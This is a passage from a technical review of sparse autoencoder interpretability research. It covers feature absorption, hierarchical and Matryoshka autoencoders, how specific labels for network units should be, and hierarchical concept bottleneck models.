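3. The decoder multiplies each active feature's vector by its activation and adds the results to reconstruct the original representation.

Training reduces the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate a feature to work out what it detects.

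The number of features in the dictionary controls how general or specific those features are. The eight-kind example shows why. If each kind of thing is represented as a list of 26 ones and zeros for the properties it has or lacks, and only one feature can be active per item, the best dictionary of each size is as follows.

| Dictionary size | Best features | Share of squared length captured |
|---|---|---|
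| 2 | Animal, vehicle | 54% |
| 4 | Dog, cat, car, bus | 92% |
| 8 | Collie, terrier and the six other kinds | 100% |

Between the second and third rows, the dog feature splits into a collie feature and a terrier feature, which is an example of feature splitting. Going from two features to four improves the reconstruction much more than going from four to eight, because dogs share so many properties. But any reduction in error still favors the split as long as the dictionary has room, because the penalty applies only to active features. Unlike category utility, an autoencoder's training objective doesn't penalize the number of categories, so the researcher limits how specific the features become by choosing the dictionary size.

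### Why an animal feature stops firing on dogs

One might expect a large dictionary to contain features at every level, so that a dog activates both "animal" and "dog". The pressure to use few active features works against this. Suppose the representation of a dog is

dog = v + αr

where v is the part that all animals share, r is the part that distinguishes dogs, and α is the size of that second part. Both v and r have length 1 and are orthogonal, as in Park and colleagues' geometry. If each active feature costs λ, the autoencoder can represent the dog in three ways.

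| Active features | Reconstruction error | Activity cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal part and dog part | 0 | 2λ | 2λ |
| One dog feature that carries both parts | 0 | λ | λ |
| Animal part only | α² | λ | λ + α² |

The single dog feature always gives the lowest loss. Once the dictionary contains it, the animal feature no longer needs to fire on dogs, though it still fires on animals that have no feature of their own. This is called feature absorption. Someone who labels the general feature "animal" will wrongly conclude that the network found no animal in a picture of a dog. The reconstruction error does not reveal this problem, because reconstruction is perfect in both of the first two rows.

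Park and colleagues anticipated part of the problem. Their vectors for animal, mammal and bird point in similar directions, which makes separate features for them hard to disentangle. They suggested representing "animal" and the step from animal to mammal instead, as in the first row of the table. They expected these features to be cleanly separated and just as easy to interpret, but representing any mammal this way takes two active features.

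Chanin and colleagues reported absorption in trained autoencoders in 2024. One example was a feature for words that start with S, which failed to fire on certain S words. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work and notes that the problem got worse as dictionaries grew. A larger dictionary has more room for specific features that can take over from general ones.

### Forcing the first features to be general

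Matryoshka autoencoders, named after the Russian nesting dolls, change the training objective to prevent this. In the version by Bussmann and colleagues (2025), a small group of features must reconstruct every input on its own. A larger group that includes the first must do the same, and so on up to the full dictionary. If the first group had an animal feature that didn't respond to dogs, the group would reconstruct dogs badly, because the dog feature belongs to a later group. The early features therefore have to cover broad categories without gaps.

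In the example above, the animal feature now fires on every dog, so the choice is between the first and third rows of the table. The dog part is worth adding only if λ is less than α². An ordinary autoencoder that represents the dog with one active feature would keep the dog feature at any λ. A Matryoshka autoencoder therefore either uses an extra active feature on each dog or loses what distinguishes dogs from other animals. Training also has to balance the errors of all the nested groups, which can make the full dictionary less accurate than if it were trained alone.

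The researcher also chooses the size of each group. The features in a tiny first group have to be very broad, while a larger first group can include some more specific ones. The levels in a Matryoshka dictionary therefore depend partly on this choice, and a feature's place in the first group doesn't show that its category has a special role in the original network.

### What makes a learned hierarchy meaningful

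Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, set out what a good hierarchy should look like and compared six kinds of autoencoder. Each feature should make sense to a person, a parent should be more general than its children, and its children should be similar to one another. The other requirements concern what happens on a particular image, for example one that shows a tennis racket:

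- If "tennis racket" is active, "tennis" should be active too. When it isn't, Grandien and colleagues call this hard absorption.
- On average, "tennis" should be at least as strongly active as "tennis racket".
- When "tennis" is active, at least one of its more specific features usually should be as well.
- The activity of "tennis" should rise with that of its children. When stronger activity in a child goes with weaker activity in the parent, the researchers call it soft absorption.

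They trained the autoencoders on image representations from three networks: CLIP, DINOv2 and Gemma-4 E2B. Most autoencoders don't produce an explicit tree, so the researchers built one by linking two features if one was usually active whenever the other was. The figures below are averages over three training runs on CLIP. Of the autoencoders in the first two Matryoshka rows, one nests by dictionary size, as in Bussmann and colleagues' version, and the other by the number of active features.

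| Autoencoder | Features in the hierarchy | Parents with their groups of children | Maximum depth | Features at depth 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Top-K | 2,120 | 225 | 3.7 | 80 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionary | 1,012 | 99 | 3.0 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested activity | 3,341 | 1,372 | 5.7 | 1,147 |
| H-SAE, with a built-in hierarchy | 6,137 | 361 | 2.0 | 0 |

In the standard autoencoder, parent features were more general than their children, and the children resembled one another. But parents were often less active than their children, and their strengths were poorly related. Nesting the dictionary made parents and children more likely to be active together, but it mostly produced abstract features, with no clear step from general to specific. Nesting the number of active features worked better. One of the resulting hierarchies put chickens under birds and divided them into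 roosters, hens and eggs, though it also put angels under birds, probably because of their wings.

H-SAE's design ensures that parent and child features are active together, but this consistency did not make the tree meaningful. The children were generally no more specific than their parents, and many features had no clear interpretation. Soft absorption also remained.

The method used to build the trees limits what researchers can learn from them about hard absorption. If an animal feature never fires on dogs, the method does not link "animal" to "dog", and the pair is left out of the results. The scores therefore cover only pairs without the most severe absorption. Grandien and colleagues suggest that a less sparse autoencoder with a consistent hierarchy may be more useful than a sparser one without it, which means accepting two active features for a dog.

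### False parents and tree-structured autoencoders

Joint activity can also link unrelated features. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) examined a feature with no clear meaning that fired on 20% of the words and word pieces in their test text. Because it was active so often, it appeared to be the parent of many unrelated features. Joint activity also made a feature for time words such as "today" and "morning" appear to be the parent of a feature for political words such as "Republican" and "Democrat", because the time feature was weakly active on the political words. Grandien and colleagues removed features that had too many links from their trees, which should help with overly active features but not necessarily with links caused by weak activity.

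Cao and colleagues therefore added a second requirement. They trained a simple classifier to find the direction in the network's representation that best identifies the child's concept, then calculated

score = the smaller of (concept direction · child vector) and (concept direction · parent vector)

A high score means both features help reconstruct the child's concept. The time feature scored high with two more specific time features and low with the political one.

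Their Tree SAE builds both requirements into training. Each feature below the top level has an assigned parent and can fire only when that parent does. The upper features must first reconstruct the input, and the lower ones then improve the reconstruction, much as in Matryoshka training. Training can also move an unused feature to another parent. Cao and colleagues report that this method finds many more coherent parent–child pairs than earlier autoencoders and does about as well as Matryoshka training on splitting and absorption.

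The firing rule prevents hard absorption between a parent and its assigned children, so low absorption between them is partly a result of the design. Soft absorption is still possible because the rule requires the parent to be active but not strongly active. The procedure also gives more children to parents with more accumulated error, whether because they fire often or reconstruct their inputs poorly. The shape of the tree therefore reflects how often things appear in the data as well as how similar they are.

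### When a general feature replaces specific ones

Chanin and colleagues use "absorption" to mean that a specific feature takes over part of a general feature's role. *HiPACE*, by Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, uses it for almost the opposite process, in which one general feature, such as "fruit", replaces several specific ones, such as "apple", "banana" and "pear".

Their theory concerns inputs in which several members of a category are active at once. If k kinds of fruit are active, each made up of a shared part v and a distinguishing part of size α, there are two simple ways to represent them. Using k specific features costs λk and leaves no error. Using one general feature with k times the strength costs only λ but leaves an error of α²k, because it loses everything that distinguishes the fruits. The two totals are equal when

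λ = α²k/(k − 1)

Above this boundary, the general feature gives a lower loss. The boundary is 2α² for two kinds of fruit and 1.5α² for three, and it approaches α² as the number grows. With only one kind of fruit there is no boundary, because one specific feature adds no more to the loss than one general feature and leaves no error. The usual examples of taxonomies resemble this last case, since a photograph of one collie shows one kind of dog. The theory therefore gives a reason for general features only when related things appear together.

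Zhang, Yuan and colleagues report that the formula was accurate to within 15% in all 30 simulated settings. But that test directly compared the costs of the two strategies, so it mainly confirms the algebra. Trained Top-K autoencoders came close to the predicted boundary in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, they kept both general and specific features, an option the formula leaves out.

The researchers then tested the theory on Pythia-160m, a small language model, using WordNet families, each a parent concept and its children. For each family, they measured how much more closely the autoencoder's features matched the parent's direction than the children's. They expected a smaller difference where the predicted boundary was higher, because the general feature would then be worthwhile less often. The correlations below control for the number of children.

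| Families | Layer 6 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 used to choose the measure | −0.68 | −0.93 |
| Unseen families (75 at layer 6, 41 at layer 11) | −0.61 | −0.91 |

None of 500 random regroupings of the children gave correlations as strong as those for the unseen families, which suggests that the pattern depends on real families. However, the researchers developed this measure only after finding that the one they had planned depended mostly on family size, and they used a different version at each layer. At layer 11, the layer 6 version did not give clearly stronger results for real families than for random groups (p = 0.108). The controls also didn't match families for word frequency or depth in WordNet, so the results can't show whether basic-level families behave differently from others.

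In a further test, adding the parent's direction to the model's activity made words for the parent category more likely, but adding a child's direction had the same median effect. The features therefore influence the model's output, but this test doesn't distinguish the general concept from the specific ones.

### Categories as sets of examples

In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation in Sparse Autoencoders*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) ask when features could separate a category from other inputs. They treat a category as the set of its examples and a feature as the set of inputs that activate it. The two match if every member activates the feature and nothing else does.

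A ReLU feature activates for everything on one side of a flat boundary in the space of representations. Suppose that, along one dimension, cats lie below 1, dogs between 2 and 3, and wolves above 4. A feature that activates above 1.5 responds to dogs and wolves, and one that activates below 3.5 responds to dogs and cats. Only dogs activate both. A concept can therefore correspond to a combination of features even if no single feature matches it.

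If a fox lies at 2.5, however, no combination of this kind can include all the dogs and exclude the fox. Zhang, Lin and colleagues prove that, in general, a finite set of ReLU features can separate a category only if no outsider lies in or right up against its convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all its members. They point out that this can be a particular problem in a taxonomy, where the features must separate a child category from the rest of its parent category. A larger dictionary can't fix this. Foxes have to be excluded from "dog" but not from "animal", so the contrast set again affects which level is easier to detect.

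Absorption is also hard to undo by combining features in the set-based approach, because a combination requires every selected feature to be active. After absorption, the set of animals consists of everything that activates the animal feature *or* the dog feature *or* the cat feature. Requiring more features can only shrink a set, so it can't recover the dogs that the animal feature misses.

The proofs show which categories features could represent but don't predict which ones training will find. They also apply mainly to ReLU autoencoders, since a Top-K feature can be inactive just because other features scored higher. The experiments used synthetic clusters, ten image classes and reviews rated one to five stars, so they don't compare the levels of a taxonomy.

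### Is there a preferred middle level?

None of these studies tests whether the basic level has a special status in how networks store concepts. They show that networks represent taxonomic relations and that autoencoders recover some of them, but they compare parents with children, or depths in a learned tree, instead of superordinate, basic and subordinate categories. In the deepest trees that Grandien and colleagues found, features became clearly more specific from the first level to the second and changed little below that. The researchers did not match these learned levels to the names people prefer.

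The strongest evidence about stability suggests that broad features outlast narrow ones. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, trained autoencoders at seven points during the training of two Pythia models and matched features that fired on the same text. In the 160-million-weight model, 43% of the quarter of features that fired most broadly early in training survived to the end, compared with 0.6% of the narrowest quarter. In the 410-million-weight model, the figures were 38% and 0.4%. These comparisons leave out the middle half, so features of intermediate breadth could still survive most often.

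"Broad" here also means that a feature fires on many kinds of text, not that it represents a superordinate category. Many of the most persistent features were for things like word boundaries, word forms and discourse markers. The study counted a feature as alive only if it fired on at least 0.5% of the sampled positions. A feature for dogs would rarely reach that rate in ordinary text, so the study probably excluded features for most of the categories in question.

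A direct test would start with categories whose basic level people have established by naming pictures, rather than with a fixed depth in WordNet. The superordinate, basic and subordinate categories would need similar numbers of examples and similar word frequencies. Researchers could then measure three things at each level:

- **Recovery:** how accurately the best feature, or a small set of features, separates members of the category from the same set of outsiders.
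- **Stability:** how often a matching feature reappears when the autoencoder starts from different random weights or has a different dictionary size. Leask and colleagues (2025) found that separately trained autoencoders can divide the same activity in inconsistent ways.
- **Category utility:** how much knowing the category improves guesses about which features are active.

Each measurement would have to cover a wide range of dictionary sizes. If the features for category utility come from the three dictionaries for the eight-kind example, the highest score depends only on the size of the dictionary.

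| Dictionary size | Category utility of "animal" | "Dog" | "Collie" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| 8 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

A peak at "dog" with one dictionary would therefore be weak evidence, because the researcher could have produced it by choosing a dictionary of four features. The evidence would be much stronger if basic-level categories stayed the easiest to recover and the most stable as the dictionary grew. Absorption could still create such a peak by strengthening dog features at the expense of animal features. To rule that out, researchers would also have to train simple classifiers on the network's original representation, without the autoencoder, and check for the same advantage.

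## Choosing how specific a label for a network's internal unit should be

A sparse autoencoder produces numbered features, and a person or a language model has to name them before anyone can use them in an explanation. Single units in a network need names too, and so do directions in its representation. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Run many images or texts through the network and record how active the unit is for each one.
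2. Collect the inputs that activate it most.
3. Ask a person or a language model what these inputs have in common, or have a program try every label in an annotated dataset.
4. Score the proposed label, preferably on new inputs.

If the inputs that activate a unit most strongly are photographs of dalmatians, then "dalmatian", "dog" and "animal" all fit them. These labels range from specific to general, and the choice among them has to be based on the data. Basic-level names, such as "dog", could be the best default labels.

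### A worked example

Suppose a researcher tests a unit on 1,000 images. Of these, 400 show animals, 100 of the animals are dogs, and 10 of the dogs are dalmatians. The unit fires on 90 dogs, nine of them dalmatians, on 30 other animals, and on nothing else. A common way to score a label is

F1 = 2 × (images that fit the label and activate the unit) ÷ (images that fit the label + images that activate the unit)

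The score is 1 if the label fits all the images that activate the unit and no others, and 0 if it fits none of the images that activate the unit. For "dog", the score is 2 × 90 ÷ (100 + 120), or 0.82.

| Label | Share of activating images that fit the label | Share of images with the label that activate the unit | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dalmatian | 7.5% | 90% | 0.14 |
| Dog | 75% | 90% | 0.82 |
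| Animal | 100% | 30% | 0.46 |

"Dog" is the best label for the unit because the unit responds equally often to dalmatians and other dogs (90% of each), but to only 10% of other animals.

That conclusion depends on which images are in the test. The next table gives the F1 scores for the same unit after the researcher removes some of the images.

| Test images | Dalmatian | Dog | Animal |
|---|---|---|---|
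| All 1,000 | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.46 |
| Without the animals that aren't dogs | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| With dalmatians as the only animals | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Animals only | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.46 |

If dogs are the only animals in the test, "dog" and "animal" fit the same images, and no scoring method could separate them. A contrast set can therefore support a label's level only if it contains the label's siblings, the other categories with the same parent. A researcher needs animals that aren't dogs, such as cats, horses and wolves, to choose "dog" over "animal", and dogs that aren't dalmatians to choose "dog" over "dalmatian".

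The last row shows that the 600 images without animals don't help choose among these three labels. They matter only for labels broader than "animal". A large test set can therefore be nearly useless for choosing how specific a label should be if most of its images fall outside all the candidate labels.

Even a few examples from sibling categories can show whether "dog" or "animal" is the better label, but the F1 scores may not make the difference obvious. If the test includes only ten other animals and one of them activates the unit, "dog" scores 0.94 and "animal" scores 0.91. The scores are close because most of the test examples are dogs, even though the unit responds to 90% of dogs and only 10% of the other animals. Comparing those two rates directly is safer.

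The researcher also has to decide how much activity counts as firing. Suppose the nine dalmatians activate the unit more strongly than anything else. If only those nine responses count as firing, "dalmatian" scores 0.95 and "dog" falls to 0.17. Someone who looks only at a unit's strongest examples may therefore choose a label that is much too specific.

### Scoring methods that favor one level

Some popular scoring methods have a built-in preference for general or specific labels. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) compares 18 scoring methods. In one common method, people judge whether a label fits the inputs that activate the unit most strongly. This measures only the first column of percentages in the worked example, where "animal" scores 100%, more than "dog". Another method generates images from the label and checks whether they activate the unit. This measures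 only the second column, where "dalmatian" ties with "dog".

Oikarinen and colleagues tested each measure for scoring labels by making correct labels artificially too broad or too narrow. They broadened a label by attaching it to random extra inputs until it covered twice as many, and narrowed it by removing it from half of its inputs. A reliable score should fall in both cases. F1 was one of five measures that passed both tests. Doubling the coverage of a perfect label always lowers F1 by a third, however rare the category is. The same change lowers plain accuracy by ten percentage points for a category that makes up 10% of the data, but by only one point for a category that makes up 1%. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a label for a rare category is specific enough.

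The researchers also ran the test with real parent categories from WordNet, because random extra inputs don't resemble them. For the output units of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, whose correct labels are known, they replaced each label with the next category up. F1 fell for 99.8% of the units. The score based only on the inputs that activate a unit most strongly never fell. The correlation between label and activity fell for 99.6% of units on all the data, but for only 70% when those strongly activating inputs made up half of the sample. Many studies of language models use that kind of sample to save money.

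These results are convincing evidence about the scoring methods, though output units may be easier to label than internal units. The test also benefited from ImageNet's many related classes, because F1 can show that "animal" is too broad a label for a dog unit only if the data include other animals.

### Concept directions and random negatives

Kim and colleagues introduced TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) in 2018 to measure whether a network's classifications depend on a concept a person has chosen. A researcher might collect 50 pictures of dalmatians and 50 random pictures, then train a simple classifier to separate the network's representations of the two sets. This classifier defines a direction in the representation. If moving the representations of fire engines slightly in that direction usually raises the network's score for "fire engine", the researcher concludes that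 the network associates dalmatians with fire engines.

Oikarinen and colleagues point out that TCAV has no check on whether its directions are good. The rule about siblings shows why a direction's level in particular is uncertain. If the 50 random pictures come from the 1,000 images in the worked example, about 45 would show no dog. A direction that responds equally to every dog would then separate dalmatians from random pictures with 95% accuracy, only slightly worse than a perfect dalmatian detector.

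This problem is smaller for broader concepts, because a random sample contains more of their siblings. For "dog", about 15 of the 50 random pictures would show other animals, so a direction for "animal" would be only 80% accurate at separating dogs from random pictures.

Random negatives also affect the direction itself. Suppose a dalmatian's representation is the sum of a part that all animals share, a part that all dogs share and a part specific to dalmatians, much as in the geometry Park and colleagues describe. Suppose also that the direction is the average dalmatian minus the average negative example. With random negatives, the direction keeps 60% of the animal part, 90% of the dog part and 99% of the dalmatian part. A network that associated fire engines with animals in general could then produce a positive result for "dalmatian".

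If the negative examples are terriers, pugs and other dogs, the animal and dog parts cancel out and only the part specific to dalmatians remains. That part might still represent spots rather than dalmatians, so the researcher should also test the direction on leopards.

### Automatic descriptions of features

Large autoencoders have far too many features for people to name, so language models usually write the descriptions. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) criticize such descriptions for being too broad and for ignoring that one feature may respond to several unrelated things. The second error is the opposite of the first, because a description that mentions only one of a feature's several triggers is too narrow.

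Descriptions that are too broad can be useless in practice. *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025) used descriptions to predict how active each feature in one part of a language model would be, then replaced the real values with the predictions. Without a correction to the distribution of the predicted values, the model performed worse even when fewer than 20% of the features were replaced. With the correction, the result was still no better than setting that part's output to zero. The paper attributes this mainly to descriptions that were not specific enough, which led to predictions of activity where there was none.

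*SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two examples from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes features with automatic descriptions. One feature was described as "web development instructions", but it responded to the programming language Dart, and texts written to match the description did not activate it at all. Another was described as "third-person singular verbs" but responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. Both descriptions were true of the examples that activated the features most strongly, but they were several levels too general.

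These examples were chosen to showcase the paper's own method, so they don't indicate how common such errors are. The paper's test also favors narrow descriptions, because texts about Dart can activate a feature strongly even if the feature also responds to other programming languages. Ruling that out requires checking what else activates the feature.

Better contrast sets address part of the problem. Ma and colleagues test descriptions on sentences that don't activate a feature but closely resemble ones that do, and they report that this exposes biases in existing methods. These sentences have the same role as the other animals in the worked example. *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* similarly suggests comparing pairs of very similar features to find the details that distinguish them.

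Contrast also helps with images. In *From Activation to Intervention* (2026), the language model GPT-5.6-Terra predicted which images would activate a feature more strongly. It did better when it saw the feature's strongest examples than when it read a description it had written from them, so putting the pattern into words lost some information. Adding examples with low activity improved the predictions substantially.

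But low-activity examples can't separate properties that always occur together. If dogs and grass always appear together in the dataset, no selection of its images will show whether a feature detects dogs or grass. So the paper also changed the feature's value and reconstructed the image to see which visual property the feature controls.

When the inputs are text, a researcher can write the missing examples. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) used a language model to propose what pattern a supposed reasoning feature detects, then to write texts that contained the pattern but no reasoning. The language model also paraphrased passages that had activated the feature, keeping their reasoning intact. A true reasoning feature should activate on the paraphrases but not on the new texts. The paper concludes that such features can instead track simpler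 cues that often accompany reasoning. Making the label more general or more specific can't correct that kind of error, because the right label is on a different branch of the category hierarchy.

There may also be no single best level. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) describes a method that can combine labels of different granularity. For one neuron in a network trained on birds, the best-scoring description mixed several levels. Separate descriptions at each level showed that the neuron responded to particular species, to birds of certain colors and to certain body parts, so a method restricted to one level would have missed some of this.

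### Comparing a model's confusions with a human taxonomy

The methods so far test one label at a time. *Abstraction Alignment* (Boggust, Bang and colleagues, 2024) tests a whole taxonomy by looking at which categories a model confuses. The method assumes a model confuses things it treats as similar, so its mistakes should show how it groups them.

The method adds up the probabilities a model gives to its most specific answers to get a probability for each broader category in the taxonomy. If a model gives "collie" 60% and "terrier" 20%, "dog" gets 80%. The researchers then measure the remaining uncertainty at each level using entropy, which is zero when all the probability is on one category. They call the drop in entropy from one level to the next "abstraction match". Here are two predictions for the eight-kind example, with the remaining uncertainty in bits.

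| Prediction | Kinds | Basic | Superordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% collie, 20% terrier, 20% Siamese | 1.37 | 0.72 | 0 |
| 60% collie, 20% sports car, 20% school bus | 1.37 | 1.37 | 0.97 |

The two predictions are equally uncertain about the kind. The first assigns a very high probability to "animal" and a fairly high probability to "dog". The second suggests a more serious problem, because the taxonomy explains little of the confusion.

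Boggust and colleagues applied this to a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes in 20 groups of five. For pictures of babies, boys, girls, men and women, moving up to "people" removed 74% of the uncertainty. But in about half of all the classifier's mistakes, its output was spread across at least four unrelated concepts. It also confused sharks with whales and dolphins, which look much alike in tiny photographs but which the taxonomy separates into fish and aquatic mammals. If a unit in this classifier responded to all three, both "fish" and "aquatic mammal" would score poorly because of how the candidate labels divide these animals.

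Merging classes into broader categories never increases entropy, so a positive match doesn't by itself show that a model has learned the human grouping. If a classifier gave 100 classes equal probability, merging them into any 20 equal groups would reduce its entropy by 35%. Comparing the real groups with random ones would show how much of a match such as 74% depends on the taxonomy.

Boggust and colleagues also tested BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, language models from 2018 and 2019, on questions about people's occupations. The taxonomy came from WordNet and had more than 1,500 concepts at nine levels. For one composer, a model wrongly answered "photographer", but it had put all its probability on kinds of artist, so "artist" would have been a correct and confident answer. A language-model researcher they interviewed suggested having models give the most specific answer whose total probability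 passes a threshold. People could label units similarly, moving up the taxonomy only as far as the evidence requires.

Abstraction Alignment uses a model's outputs, so it can't show what any particular unit detects. But it can show which human categories are plausible labels and which ones don't seem to fit the model's outputs.

### Three lists of basic-level names

Labeling units with basic-level names requires a list of those names, and the available lists differ greatly. Wang and Cottrell built a list of 308 categories from ImageNet's 1,000 classes and the 860 broader categories above them. They asked online workers to classify each one as superordinate, basic or subordinate, using criteria from the 1976 experiments such as similar shape and shared movements, and settled some of the disagreements by hand.

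Xie, Cai and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4 to group ImageNet's classes into "one level of higher categories" for the two-level concept model in *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model*. They call the resulting 61 groups basic-level categories, but their prompt didn't mention the basic level or how people name things. Ecoset instead uses 565 common nouns and, according to Sawyer and colleagues, leaves out candidates that people rated as too abstract.

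| List | Categories | Criterion | ImageNet classes per category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Cottrell | 308 | People's judgments of level, with some disagreements settled by hand | 3.2 |
| Xie and colleagues | 61 | GPT-4's grouping into higher categories | 16.4 |
| Ecoset | 565 | Word frequency and concreteness | Not based on ImageNet classes |

None of these lists comes from asking people to name things freely. The list of 308 contains "dog" and "bird", but also "bovid", "procyonid" and "electro-acoustic transducer", which hardly anyone would say on seeing a cow, a raccoon or a loudspeaker. Filtering by frequency and concreteness would probably exclude such words, but it doesn't select a single level of specificity, since both "dog" and "animal" are common and fairly concrete. GPT-4's groups average 16 classes per category, so they are probably often superordinate.

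The same method gave Xie and colleagues 70 groups for 200 bird species and nine groups for 365 kinds of places. If "bird" is the basic level, all 70 bird groups are subordinate. A claim that a unit matches a basic-level category therefore means little unless it specifies which list of basic-level categories was used, and a result that holds for only one list may reflect how that list's makers chose the categories.

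### Should labels default to the basic level?

The main reason to use basic-level names is that they help the reader. The names are familiar, so readers don't have to look them up. The 1976 results on shapes and attributes suggest that they are also visual and distinctive, so a reader can picture what should activate the unit. Xie and colleagues add that an explanation is more natural if it says something is a bird before saying that its gray back makes it a chickadee.

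Xie and colleagues also leave out "animal" because it depends on properties such as being alive or breathing, which are hard to see in a picture. They leave out "canine" because such intermediate names can be uncommon and too similar to the categories around them. These are reasonable ways to choose words that people will understand, but they are unrelated to what a unit detects.

A policy of using only basic-level names can rule out a more informative label. In the worked example, the unit also fired on 30 animals that weren't dogs. Suppose the test set contains 40 wolves, foxes and other wild canines, including all 30 of those animals. "Canine" then fits 140 images, 120 of which activate the unit, so its F1 is 0.92, compared with 0.82 for "dog". "Canine" would therefore give a reader more information about what the unit detects, but it isn't a basic-level name.

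Human raters may not notice when a label is too general. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), which studies how to evaluate descriptions with online workers, acknowledges that these workers might prefer simple descriptions to complex ones that require specialist knowledge. Language models that write descriptions could have a similar bias if they favor common, general nouns, as some vision-language models do when naming pictures. If a unit responds to one breed of dog, a test without other breeds would reveal neither bias, because "dog" would fit every example.

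Many features have no basic-level name. The Dart feature and the "Hates" feature don't correspond to everyday objects, and neither does an animal feature that doesn't activate on dogs because of absorption. The best descriptions of such features may be long and awkward.

A basic-level name such as "dog" is a sensible first guess for a unit that seems to detect everyday objects, because it is easy to understand and test. The researcher can then check the unit's response to related animals, such as wolves and cats, and to several kinds of dog. If no single word fits, the label can include the exceptions. "Dogs (90%) and wild canines (75%), but no other animals" is less elegant than "dog", but it lets a reader predict how the unit will respond to a wolf.

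## Concept bottleneck models with more than one level

A concept bottleneck model has named concepts built in, so nobody has to label its units after training. It first scores the concepts and then predicts the class from those scores alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write this as

prediction = f(g(x))

where g turns an input x, such as an X-ray, into scores for concepts such as "bone spurs", and f turns the scores into a prediction, such as the severity of arthritis. These models were about as accurate as ordinary networks on the tasks they studied. A doctor who disagrees with a score can also change it and see how the prediction changes.

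The model can explain a class only with concepts on its list, so the designer has to decide how general those concepts should be. In the eight-kind example, if the list contains only features that all animals or all dogs share, collies and terriers have identical scores, so f can't tell them apart and will mislabel about half the dogs.

Real scores are graded, which can hide the problem. If "fur" scores 0.93 for most collies and 0.88 for most terriers, f can use the difference to name the breed correctly. The explanation will still list fur, four legs and a tail, which fit a terrier just as well. This is leakage, in which concept scores carry information about the class beyond what the concepts' names mean. *Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) gives the example of a model that recognizes cats partly by "body paint" and "doors".

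Adding more concepts can make leakage worse. Many recent models calculate the scores as s = Cz, where z is the image's representation and each row of C is the vector for one concept's name. With as many concepts as z has dimensions, C normally has an inverse, and for any set of weights w

w · z = (wC⁻¹) · s

So any linear classifier on the representation has an exact equivalent on the scores, whatever the concepts are called. Wang and Paschke note that even random words would work. A designer therefore can't solve the problem just by listing every feature at every level. Several newer models try to organize the concepts by level instead.

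### Two concept layers and two classifiers

HIL-CBM, the model by Xie and colleagues that groups ImageNet's classes into 61 broader categories, predicts both a general category, such as "dog", and a specific class, such as "Tibetan mastiff". Each prediction has its own explanation. Xie and colleagues build the model in five steps:

1. GPT-4 lists features that help people recognize each class and things they often see around it. It does this separately for general and specific classes. A filter removes concepts that are too long, too similar to a class name or rarely active. For ImageNet, 366 general concepts remain.
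2. A pretrained network processes the image, and two concept layers turn the result into scores, one layer for general concepts and one for specific ones. Training makes each concept's scores follow CLIP's ratings of how well the images match that concept's name.
3. An extra loss, called visual consistency, compares saliency maps for the two layers. These maps show how strongly each region of the image affects the scores. The loss is the squared difference between the maps, so training pushes both layers to rely on the same region.
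4. Two classifiers train separately, one on each concept layer. A penalty sets most of their weights to zero, so that each class depends on only a few concepts.
5. The classifiers then train together with another loss, called semantic consistency, to discourage pairs of predictions such as "golden retriever" and "cat".

Visual consistency connects the levels only loosely, because the formula adds up all the scores in a layer before it compares the maps. It can make both layers depend on the part of the picture that shows the dog, but it doesn't link "fur" to "black and white fur".

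Semantic consistency doesn't compare the two predictions with each other either. For a picture of a collie, the loss is, apart from constants,

−log p(collie) − log p(dog)

where the probabilities of all the general and specific classes together add up to 1. "Siamese" with "dog" gets a better score than "Siamese" with "cat", although only the second pair is consistent. The loss makes the predictions agree only insofar as it makes them correct. After this training, the specific prediction belonged to the predicted general category for 84.4% of ImageNet pictures, up from 80.8% without it. For about one picture in six, the two explanations therefore still concern different branches of the taxonomy.

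The specific classifier also never receives the general concepts or the general prediction. The model makes the two predictions in parallel, although the explanation reads as if the model had first identified a dog and then its breed.

### Where the extra accuracy comes from

Xie and colleagues tested HIL-CBM on four datasets. The table compares it with the most accurate earlier concept models that use few concepts per class and also start from a pretrained ResNet. The last column shows how well a similar classifier predicts the general categories from the network's representation without using concepts.

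| Dataset (general categories) | Best earlier concept model, specific classes | HIL-CBM, specific classes | HIL-CBM, general categories | No concepts, general categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (20) | 68.4% | 69.5% | 73.6% | 72.4% |
| CUB birds (70) | 74.4% | 75.4% | 83.1% | 83.8% |
| Places365 (9) | 46.7% | 47.6% | 57.9% | 62.7% |
| ImageNet (61) | 75.3% | 75.5% | 81.5% | 82.5% |

HIL-CBM was more accurate on specific classes in all four cases, but its lead on ImageNet was only 0.2 percentage points, less than the 0.4 points by which its accuracy varied when Xie and colleagues changed the weights of the two consistency losses. On general categories, it did worse than the classifier without concepts on three of the four datasets. With a vision transformer in place of the ResNet, HIL-CBM scored 79.43% on ImageNet's specific classes and 79.55% on birds, compared with 78.45% and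 79.50% for the best earlier model.

HIL-CBM has more concepts than a one-level model, which could explain its accuracy. To check this, Xie and colleagues enlarged the concept list of Label-Free CBM, an earlier one-level model, to the same size. The next table shows the results of this control alongside their tests of each loss.

| Model | ImageNet, specific classes | CUB, specific classes |
|---|---|---|
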